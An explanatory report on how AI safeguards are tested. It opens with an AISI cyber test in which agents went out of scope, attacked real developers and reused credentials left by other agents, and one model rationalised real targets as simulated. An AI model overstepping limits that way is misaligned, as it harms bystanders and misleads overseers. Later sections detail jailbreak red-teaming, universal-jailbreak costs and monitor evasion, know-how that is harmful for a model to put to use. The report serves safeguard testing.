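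AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The ten were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, where the classifiers are on. The tasks were also hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But the prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also went out of scope in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) needed that instruction.

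The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and account details in public for other agents working on the same task, and later agents used them. CyberScoop reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reused access credentials that another agent had left. Testers normally treat repeated runs as independent samples when they calculate a success rate and its margin of error, and that calculation is wrong if one run can help the next.

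### What the replays showed about realism

Testers usually try to solve evaluation awareness by making tests more realistic, hoping that a model that believes a situation is real will act as it would in use. Mythos 5's behaviour in a UK cyber test casts doubt on this. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model wrote in its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". Yet it apparently still decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

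In a study published in October, AISI replayed the scenario by giving Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either letting it continue or asking it whether going ahead would be harmful. In some versions, AISI edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. In what AISI calls motivated reasoning, the model often wrongly concluded that a target was simulated, but never that a simulated target was real.

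These results have two possible explanations. If Mythos 5 attacks whether or not the target is real, its behaviour under test is a fair guide to its behaviour in use, and making tests more realistic would add little. If it doesn't believe testers who tell it that something is real, its behaviour in a situation it fully accepts as real remains unknown. The one-sided mistakes fit the first explanation better, since they look like excuses for something the model was going to do anyway. But a replay is itself a test, so the model has some reason to suspect a simulation, and AISI accepts that models might act differently if they know they are in one.

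Asking a model whether something is harmful is a poor substitute for watching what the model does. A tester who only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was harmful would have judged the model much safer than it was.

In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. So the setting alone doesn't explain the behaviour. The Indian Express reports that AISI also found motivated reasoning more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

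The replays also suggest a limit to the advantage of separate classifiers. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's reasoning made the actions look justified. A monitor that reads the main model's explanations can repeat its mistakes, a risk that is lower if the monitor looks only at the actions.

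### What containment costs testers

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. Cyber tests used to have it by default. AISI is also building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test, and adding checks that every task has a legitimate solution. iTnews reports that AISI had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts.

In four incidents, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside testing partner's configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. Its first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review by Claude, and Anthropic found no other incidents as serious. The company paused outside cybersecurity testing and later resumed it with hardened sandboxes, live monitoring and stricter requirements for third parties,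 according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. OpenAI said it would review its procedures, including how it assesses requests for internet access and when a test must stop.

These precautions are necessary, but they can change the results. Real attackers have internet access, so a model tested offline may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it. An obviously sealed environment also gives the model another clue that it is being tested. But a closed network removes some opportunities to cheat, which makes the model's successes easier to trust.

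Testers can recover some of the lost realism by keeping local copies of the tools an attacker would download and building imitation websites for the agent to use. This takes staff time, which is scarce if the government has a model for only 30 days. A tester who doesn't have the time should report the restrictions along with the score and increase the safety margin to account for the tools the model did not have.

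## Attacking the safeguards and measuring the effort it takes

In the invented example, a red team spent 40 hours getting 30 of the model's 70 usable answers past the safeguards. Another team might have got five, or all 70, because the result depends on who attacks, what they have to work with and what counts as an answer. Testers should settle these three things before the attack begins.

### Setting up the attack

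*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* probably contains the most detailed published procedure. Its example is a hypothetical developer defending against novices who have less than $30,000 and will spend more than two weeks on the attempt.

Specialists in the threat start by writing a set of harmful requests that covers the help someone would need to cause the harm. If they leave out the step where novices usually get stuck, the test may show only that the safeguards protect information that was already easy to get. Some harms, such as hacking, can be carried out in too many ways for any set to cover, so the developer can instead choose requests that are unusually easy to get past the safeguards, such as ones that resemble legitimate work. If attackers fail on those, they will probably fail on the rest.

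The developer next recruits contractors with a record of evading safeguards, and members of the public through a bounty. Contractors get a wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, while bounty participants get paid only for requests they fulfil. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer or gain from the release. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than their peers, to keep the others motivated. That rule could remove someone who is spending 200 hours on an unusual idea, because they look much like someone who has stopped trying.

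The red team needs at least the resources that real attackers would have, including the internet, other AI models, a cash budget, access to any black market in jailbreaks, and whatever the developer plans to publish about its safeguards. Red-teamers may word requests however they like and start with the easiest ones. Real attackers need answers in a particular order, so this freedom makes the safeguards look somewhat weaker than they are, which is safer than making them look stronger. Training the safeguards on the team's attempts could make them work better against this team than against other attackers, so the developer should not do so, except for patching that the public product will also get.

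Finally, a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the pre-mitigation model's answer). If the pre-mitigation answer contains ten details an attacker needs and the red team extracts six, the score is about 0.6. A score of 1 means only that the safeguards did not make the answer less helpful. In the example, attackers could score 1 on all 30 questions that the model gets wrong and be no better off.

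Testers must also decide whether the red team should know the right answers. A criminal who acts on a wrong answer loses time, so the most realistic design hides the answers and penalises wrong submissions. This design stops working if the red-teamers already know the subject or have seen the questions in an earlier round. Giving them the answers avoids that problem but makes their task easier, because they can see immediately where the model went wrong. The example safety case hides the answers and allows one guess every five minutes, with no penalty for wrong guesses.

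### The evasion-cost curve

For each attacker, testers then plot the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. The total alone can hide the most important difference between two results. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 30 answers in 40 hours. Ana gets one answer every 80 minutes. Ben gets nothing for 38 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and collects all 30 answers in the last two hours. Another 30 answers would take Ana about 40 hours and Ben about two.

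Estimates of the effort an attack takes have to include the attackers who never succeed. Suppose five people attack for up to 40 hours each. One finds a jailbreak after 10 hours, another after 30, and the other three find nothing. The two successes took 20 hours on average, but the team spent 160 hours in all, or 80 per success. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which measures how readily AI agents assist with illicit tasks, accounts for failed attacks with the statistics that medical researchers use for survival times. An attack that has not worked by the end of the budget counts as unfinished, so it still lowers the estimated rate of success.

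The developer adds time for the accounts an attacker would have lost to bans, combines the curves, and extends the trend beyond the hours tested. Extending the trend is the least reliable step, because one discovery like Ben's can turn a flat curve nearly vertical, so the example safety case recommends that the red team keep attacking after release.

### Fixed prompts, automated search, experts and bounties

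Testers can save a lot of work by running a fixed set of known attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that such a set raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% across the systems tested, although it lowered the share for three of them (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6).

Those three models are not really safer under attack. Developers patch jailbreaks that circulate widely, and a familiar one may make a model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered. A real attacker would notice this and make the request without the jailbreak. Fixed sets are also a poor measure of progress. In the previous version of the benchmark, attacks added 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 now, but the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and graders.

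Automated search goes further by generating new attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test of four models by FAR.AI. Software combined known building blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tried every attack on a few requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber harms. It then dropped those that mostly failed and ran the rest on 72 requests per area. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

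| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of those found by random search. However, the two methods gave largely similar results on which models were weak on which kinds of harm. Random search therefore seems useful for ranking safeguards with little effort, but not for estimating how long they would delay a skilled person.

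The dollar figures are less certain than the ranking. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards at $24. The full report also gives $206 for an attacker who wants to be sure the jailbreak works reliably, and $954 for one who skips the cheap first screening. All three figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

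When Timm and colleagues checked the automated grader against human judgements, it had missed 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If those misses are spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. This may partly explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. Passing the test was possible, since ten expert-built attacks did so against the older Grok 4.3, but the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology is still weaker evidence than it looks.

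The FAR.AI test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which a serious attacker would use. Results for OpenAI's models show how much such an omission can matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI developed one for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours, as the security company Penligent reports from OpenAI's system card (the safety document published with a model).

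These findings are consistent, because OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to AISI's reports and FAR.AI tested later versions with simpler attacks. But a reader who saw only FAR.AI's zeros would have badly underestimated what a well-equipped expert team could do. AISI expected further work on GPT-5.6 to find similar jailbreaks.

Automated search can miss jailbreaks that experts find, even when it uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, and AISI still found universal jailbreaks of its own.

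Public bounties attract people no company would have thought to hire. Anthropic finds that bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex weaknesses that require deep technical knowledge. A bounty has to pay enough to compete with other buyers, because someone with a working jailbreak can also sell it. In the example safety case, the developer therefore buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them.

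A sensible test would use all four methods, starting with the cheapest. Fixed sets catch obvious failures, automated search shows where to look for weaknesses, and experts and bounties help estimate how much effort an attack takes. If a model fails on the fixed sets, there is little point in paying for experts or bounties.

### AISI's results

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were about as accurate as those a similar model without safeguards would have given.

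The time needed to break safeguards has increased a lot for some systems. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards, using an attack that was already public. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The fortyfold increase is real progress, but it is based on one search per model. If discoveries arrive at random at a constant average rate, a single seven-hour search is compatible with a true average of about two to 280 hours. The 10-minute and seven-hour figures also measure different things, because the 10-minute jailbreak didn't require anyone to invent anything. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, AISI red-teamer Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric".

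AISI's other comparisons show that one figure cannot describe all of a product's safeguards. With one model, the team took about five hours to get past the biological safeguards and about 10 minutes to get past those for other kinds of harm. Across recent models from different developers, times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Even within one kind of harm, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. A developer that wants to rely on its safeguards against both biological and cyber misuse therefore has to test both.

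Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097) in an analysis by AISI, although many people had expected smarter models to be harder to fool. AISI compared each model's score on a set of hard science questions with its robustness in a public competition, run with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked models acting as agents. Davies attributes the large gains in robustness to deliberate investment by developers, for example in classifiers. He also reports that attackers have improved whenever defenders have.

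The newer figures do not extend the trend neatly. The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the "hours" for GPT-5.6 are for hacking. AISI had found models much easier to jailbreak for hacking than for biology, so these times may well represent an improvement. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, but AISI could not verify the final version. CAISI has published no comparable times, though Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* that CAISI's researchers found the model's safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

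### Anthropic's classifiers after the first bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the first large public attack on a system of this kind. Participants filed 113 reports, 17 of which Anthropic's bounty programme marked as not applicable. Anthropic did not know how long participants had worked, so it used activity logs and a survey to estimate a total of between 3,241 and 7,417 hours.

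The early results were promising, but the design did not hold up. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further attacks on it and on three successors. Red-teamers had to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so for all eight.

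| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Version for production | 198,000 | 1 | None |

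Bounty participants sent the two-stage version 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty then found several, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention the experts' success only in a footnote, but it matters a lot for estimating risk from a bounty.

The production version has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, at 0.005 per thousand queries compared with 0.019 for the oldest system, but the difference could be due to chance. At the oldest system's rate, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The queries were also not independent, because red-teamers send long runs of variations on one idea.

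The improvement in usability is much clearer. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial, down from the 0.38% Anthropic reported for its 2025 design. Testers should always report this rate alongside the effort needed to evade the classifier, since a classifier can be made impossible to jailbreak by having it block everything.

### What the 2025 government tests found and fixed

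In their 2025 collaborations with AI companies, AISI and CAISI found weaknesses that the companies had missed. AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in all, including new ways to create universal jailbreaks.

At OpenAI, some of AISI's reports led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how the company enforced its policies, and some to further training of the classifiers. AISI found several faults in how the product was set up that let harmful material in or out without moderation. Testing the classifiers alone would not have revealed these faults. OpenAI also turned AISI's universal jailbreaks into a standing test for its monitors.

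OpenAI reports that, by the end, universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and that AISI triggered many moderation flags while developing them. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing such an attack. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than at the start.

Government testers built a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's usual detection methods. The company redesigned the architecture of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, instead of just patching the flaw. The testers also built software that gradually improved a mediocre jailbreak into an effective universal one. Access to the classifiers' scores was particularly helpful, because the testers could see whether a failed attempt had come close.

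CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf, dealt with a different danger, attacks on the customer. CAISI found two vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. It first thought that OpenAI's protections made both useless to an attacker. If it had stopped there, the safeguards would have passed the test, but after further analysis it found a way round them that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

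NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work led to concrete security improvements. The companies' accounts show that the safeguards improved but not by how much, because they don't report how long each successive version took to break.

### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a red team attacks for 1,000 hours and finds no universal jailbreak. If discoveries arrive at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of finding none in that time is e^(−1000*λ*), which is 5% when *λ* is about 0.003. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Timm and colleagues used a version of it to get their $14,000 figure.

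After release, 1,000 people might each spend 20 hours attacking the model. If those 20,000 hours were comparable to the red team's, they would yield 60 universal jailbreaks at the upper bound. The bound is the highest rate that fits the test result reasonably well, so 60 is not a forecast. But even if the true rate is only 1 per 1,000 hours, the public would find about 20, and the red team had a 37% chance of finding none.

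The first discovery does most of the damage, because other people can copy it. A developer might therefore want 95% confidence that the chance of even one discovery in those 20,000 hours is below 5%. Showing this through failed attacks alone would take about 1.2 million hours, or some 650 years of full-time work for one person, which is more than any red team can do.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the production version of Anthropic's classifiers and found no universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of 1.7 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. The bound depends on knowing how many hours testers spent. If that number were as uncertain as Anthropic's estimate for the first bounty, the bound for a team that found nothing could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 per 1,000 hours.

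The larger problem is the assumption that discoveries come at a constant rate. They could come more slowly after release than the bound suggests, because most members of the public are less skilled than a paid red team and know less about the safeguards. Many will repeat what the team already tried, and the developer will be banning accounts and patching weaknesses in the meantime.

Attackers could find jailbreaks faster, because they share ideas and new product features give them new ways to attack. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours people need to find a jailbreak by hand don't set a lower limit on the effort an attacker needs.

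Attackers also differ too much in skill for their hours to be interchangeable. Suppose one attacker in 200 has the talent to break a system. A red team of ten has about a 5% chance of including such a person, however long it works, but 1,000 members of the public would include about five. This is a good reason to spread a fixed budget over more people, even though each then has less time to learn the system.

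When a defence stops almost every attack, testers cannot tell whether its layers fail together or separately. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one classifier let through only 1% of the attacks. Three estimates of how consistently the same attacks got past it were −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704, which are useless as measurements. Testers can get round this problem by switching off some layers and attacking the rest, if the developer lets them.

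### Compliance and useful help

Most jailbreak tests count how often a model complies, but AISI warns that compliance may not indicate risk. A compliant answer can be wrong, or a novice may be unable to use it. SecurityWeek reported that when someone claimed in 2026 to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. A developer has an interest in saying this, but the distinction between complying and giving harmful help is sound, and outsiders can have experts grade the answers to check whether they would help someone cause harm.

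In the joint tests of 2024, a jailbreak barely reduced Claude's accuracy on science questions, but *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks made a model's answers up to 91% less useful. It found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced the quality of the answers, and the reduction was just as large in more capable models. If jailbreaks still reduced quality this much, a count of compliant answers would greatly exaggerate the danger.

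Jailbreaks probably don't make the best models much less capable now. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models, using harmless science questions in place of dangerous ones. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real products. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 7.7%. At those rates, out of 45 questions each model could answer correctly without a jailbreak, Haiku would still get about 30 right and Opus about 42. The most advanced jailbreaks caused almost no loss. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on this loss in a safety case, even though their own company would benefit from counting it.

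The questions were multiple choice, which is easier than guiding someone through a long project. Performance fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agent's task the average loss was 40%. A jailbreak might therefore still make a model less effective in a long hacking operation. However, according to Penligent, AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 did not appear to lower its scores on public hacking benchmarks. Testers should therefore measure the loss separately for each jailbreak and each kind of task.

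Expert graders can judge whether an answer is correct and complete, but finding out whether a beginner could follow it requires a trial with novices.

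## Testing account checks, bans, patching and open-weight safeguards

A red team that attacks a model for 40 hours mostly tests the safeguards that work within a conversation, such as refusal training and classifiers. The developer has usually agreed not to close the team's accounts, and the test ends before anyone reviews the logs. A real attacker may have to prove an identity, replace several banned accounts and start again when the developer patches the jailbreak. A test that omits these obstacles makes a company's service look easier to misuse than it is. With an open-weight model, the usual mistake is to test only the model as released, which makes it look harder to misuse than it is because anyone can remove its safeguards.

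### What testers can check before release

Developers can rehearse part of every account-level safeguard before release. The rest depends on what real customers and criminals do.

| Safeguard | Testable before release | Known only in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | How long a hired team needs to open another account | What criminals pay for false identities |
| Bans | How many flags an attack sets off, and whether the account closes when it should | How many banned people return, and how many innocent customers lose their accounts |
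| Later review of logs | How much planted misuse the reviewers find, and how quickly | How much real misuse they miss |
| Rapid patching | How soon a fix is ready, and whether it stops close variants | How long a jailbreak circulates before the developer hears of it |
| Restricted access for vetted users | Whether false applicants get in | Whether approved users share or misuse their access |

It is easy to test log review badly by making misuse far more common than it is in real traffic. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, ten of which are serious misuse, and its monitor flags 90% of the misuse and 0.05% of everything else. The reviewers get about 5,000 flags a day, of which nine are serious misuse. Giving them 20 transcripts, half of them harmful, would show very little about whether they can find those nine. A better test is to plant a few harmful conversations in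 the traffic of the developer's previous model, without telling the reviewers, and measure how long they take to find them.

A delay in detecting misuse can matter as much as the detection rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest simulated network took 15.4 hours, so a review the next day could identify the culprit but would probably not prevent the break-in.

### Adding the cost of bans

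*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* recommends testing bans separately from the main red-teaming test. If the developer kept closing accounts during the main test, red-teamers would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would depend more on luck. Accounts therefore stay open in that test, but the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their records, which gives them a reason to avoid suspicion.

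A second red team finds out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open a new account, as a banned attacker would have to. The team can't lawfully try everything a criminal might, so experts estimate the cost of the illegal methods.

This estimate can decide whether the safeguards pass. In the invented example, the red-teamer Ana got 30 answers in 40 hours, at a steady rate. Suppose she set off 400 flags, enough to lose 20 accounts. If each new account takes three hours to get, the same work takes her 100 hours. She then has only 12 answers after 40 hours, short of the 20 that the requirement counts as success. If each new account takes 15 minutes, the work takes 45 hours, and she succeeds with about 27 answers after 40 hours.

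The safety case suggests that developers need to run the account test only once for each set of identity checks, and may even be able to rely on existing studies instead. That seems optimistic, because the price of a false identity can change, and AI may lower it. AISI already tests whether models can pass simplified versions of the identity checks that financial services use.

Adding hours also doesn't account for the fear of getting caught. The hypothetical developer reports the worst offenders to the police, which doesn't worry a hired red-teamer but may put off a nervous amateur. The method therefore probably underestimates how well identity checks work against such people. But it can overestimate the effect of bans when attackers share jailbreaks. If 390 of Ana's 400 flags came while she was developing her attack and ten while she was using it, someone who copied the finished attack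 would draw too few flags to lose even one account. Testers should therefore record flags from developing an attack separately from flags from using it.

### Matching the speed of patching

The hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. In a test, a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak in the morning can get every request on the list answered before the next update. A real attacker does most of the work away from the computer, so they might need only a few answers a day and may find the next day that the jailbreak has stopped working.

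To correct for this, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* has the developer patch every 24 hours or after a red-teamer gets three requests answered, whichever comes first. The safety case assumes that a real attacker could benefit from at most three answers a day. Ben, the red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak after 38 hours and then collected 30 answers in two hours, would get three answers under this rule before the developer patched the system.

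This adjustment may overstate how well the safeguards work, although the safety case describes it as conservative. An attacker who already knows what to ask can collect 30 answers in an afternoon and use them over the next month. Patching would then stop only the questions that came up during the work. A safer choice of *N* would be the number of useful questions an attacker could ask in a day, which could be far more than three.

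An automated hacking agent can use each answer immediately, so daily patching may offer almost no protection against the person who finds the jailbreak. The safety case says developers probably couldn't update their safeguards fast enough to stop harms that happen quickly, and it does not resolve the problem.

Testers also have to patch only the jailbreaks that the developer would have noticed. In real use, the hypothetical developer learns of jailbreaks from its output classifiers, the internet and people claiming bounties. During a test, it can also see the answers that red-teamers submit for grading. If it uses those answers to write patches, it will fix jailbreaks that it would have missed in real use.

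When jailbreaks are rare, testers have few chances to see how well patching works. The safety case suggests making several variations of each jailbreak and giving them to different red-teamers. This helps show whether a patch stops a family of attacks or only one version. But ten variations of one jailbreak are much weaker evidence than ten separate discoveries, since a patch that stops one variation will probably stop most of the others.

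### Layers that fail together

Using several imperfect safeguards together is called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident normally happens only if the holes line up. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests, like the input and output classifiers described earlier, together miss 1% if they fail independently and 10% if they miss the same requests.

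*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the formula for the cases in between. If two layers examine the same input and miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the attacks, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. For the two filters, the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, which is more than five times what multiplying the miss rates would suggest.

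Correlations of about that size occur in practice. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, so the second judge missed about half of what the first had missed. Combining one of the judges with a layer of fixed text rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% alone, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and the judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

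Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the system. Extra rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that had slipped past any group of three judges. The good result for rules also has limits. Their developers had added some of them after seeing part of the test material, and the rules missed 52.9% of an outside collection. The test also didn't include attacks adapted to the safeguards, and an attacker who knows a fixed rule can avoid it.

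Similar failures are an old problem in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes.

Testing safeguards one at a time can underestimate how many attacks get through all of them together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes attacks on a stack of seven safeguards around a small open model. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the estimate built from separate tests was lower than the share of attacks that got through the whole stack. The best layer let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another, so a miss rate depends on the attack as well as the safeguard.

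Account-level safeguards can be even more dependent on one another, because many of them rely on the same classifiers to detect misuse. In the example safety case, the classifiers' records of suspicious requests lead to bans and reports to the police, and the output classifiers also supply jailbreaks for patching. An attack that the classifiers miss may therefore trigger none of the other measures. If a developer assumes that the classifiers, bans, log review and patching each miss 10% of attacks, and multiplies those rates together, it will conclude that one attack in 10,000 succeeds. But if the other three depend on the classifiers, the true figure could be close to one in ten.

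Testers can avoid this error by taking the attacks that got past the classifiers and measuring how many of them the remaining layers stop. Developers can reduce the dependence by giving some layers another source of information, for example by having staff read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

### Vetted access and rebuilt tools

Developers usually publish the parameters of biological AI tools, specialised models for tasks such as designing proteins, but some keep implementation details private for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiers of access, which would make misuse less likely and give developers a basis for overseeing use. Testers can submit false applications to check how well applicants are vetted. But vetting does little good if people who fail it can build the tool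 themselves, and Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help them do so.

AISI and SecureBio tested this in *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study that AISI announced on 26 October 2026. The researchers asked four coding agents to rebuild biological tools, giving them each tool's training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing it. The agents had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. Each made three attempts under each condition, and the researchers scored the rebuilt tools against the originals on one main measure.

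One of the three tools was closed-source and designed drug-like molecules. All four agents averaged at least 99% of its score, even when given only the abstract. The second tool, ProteinMPNN, is a widely used program that designs protein sequences. Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% of its score from the abstract and 109.5% from the full paper, while the other agents averaged between 77% and 92% from the full paper. No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on it, but only by looking up known protein structures instead of building a tool to generate new ones. An attempt cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

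These results exaggerate the danger in some ways. A real attacker would have to find the training data. The scores covered one function of each tool, and a chemically valid molecule may be useless. ProteinMPNN's code is public, and 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild the tool showed clear or possible signs that the agent remembered details of the code. Only three of the 24 attempts on the closed tool showed such signs. That makes the closed-tool result more relevant to managed access, although it covers a single tool, the simplest of the three. The failure on RFdiffusion3 isn't very reassuring, however, because the tool's own training code also scored zero in 12 hours on the same hardware.

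Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code does not by itself guarantee control over access. A developer that tests only its vetting will therefore overestimate the protection. It should also test, preferably before publishing, how much of the tool a coding agent can rebuild from everything it plans to publish. Whichever is easier, getting past the vetting or rebuilding the tool, limits how much the restriction can achieve.

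Testers also need to examine agents and tools together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may have capabilities that are not apparent when testers evaluate each alone.

The coding agents' own safeguards could help protect restricted tools. Claude Fable 5 refused to attempt the rebuilding tasks, so the researchers left it out. But two of the agents that did the tasks, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, are open-weight models, and both matched the closed tool.

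### Filtering the training data of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to close, and its other safeguards offer little protection. AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, that users can switch off separate monitoring models, and that the developer can't patch jailbreaks in copies it doesn't host. The main remaining option is to remove material from the training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

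*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, whereas earlier methods struggled to withstand more than a few dozen. AISI, which took part in the work, described filtering as over ten times more effective against such fine-tuning than defences added after training. Even so, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filtering in the earlier study would cost less than $100.

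Their own study, which AISI announced on the same day as the rebuilding study, tested filtering on protein language models. These learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They compared how well the models filled in hidden parts of a protein, predicted the effects of mutations and predicted which parts of a protein touch.

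Filtering mainly affected predictions about viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered version improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered version at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The protection was uneven, since most of the loss came from one family of viruses and some other families showed almost none.

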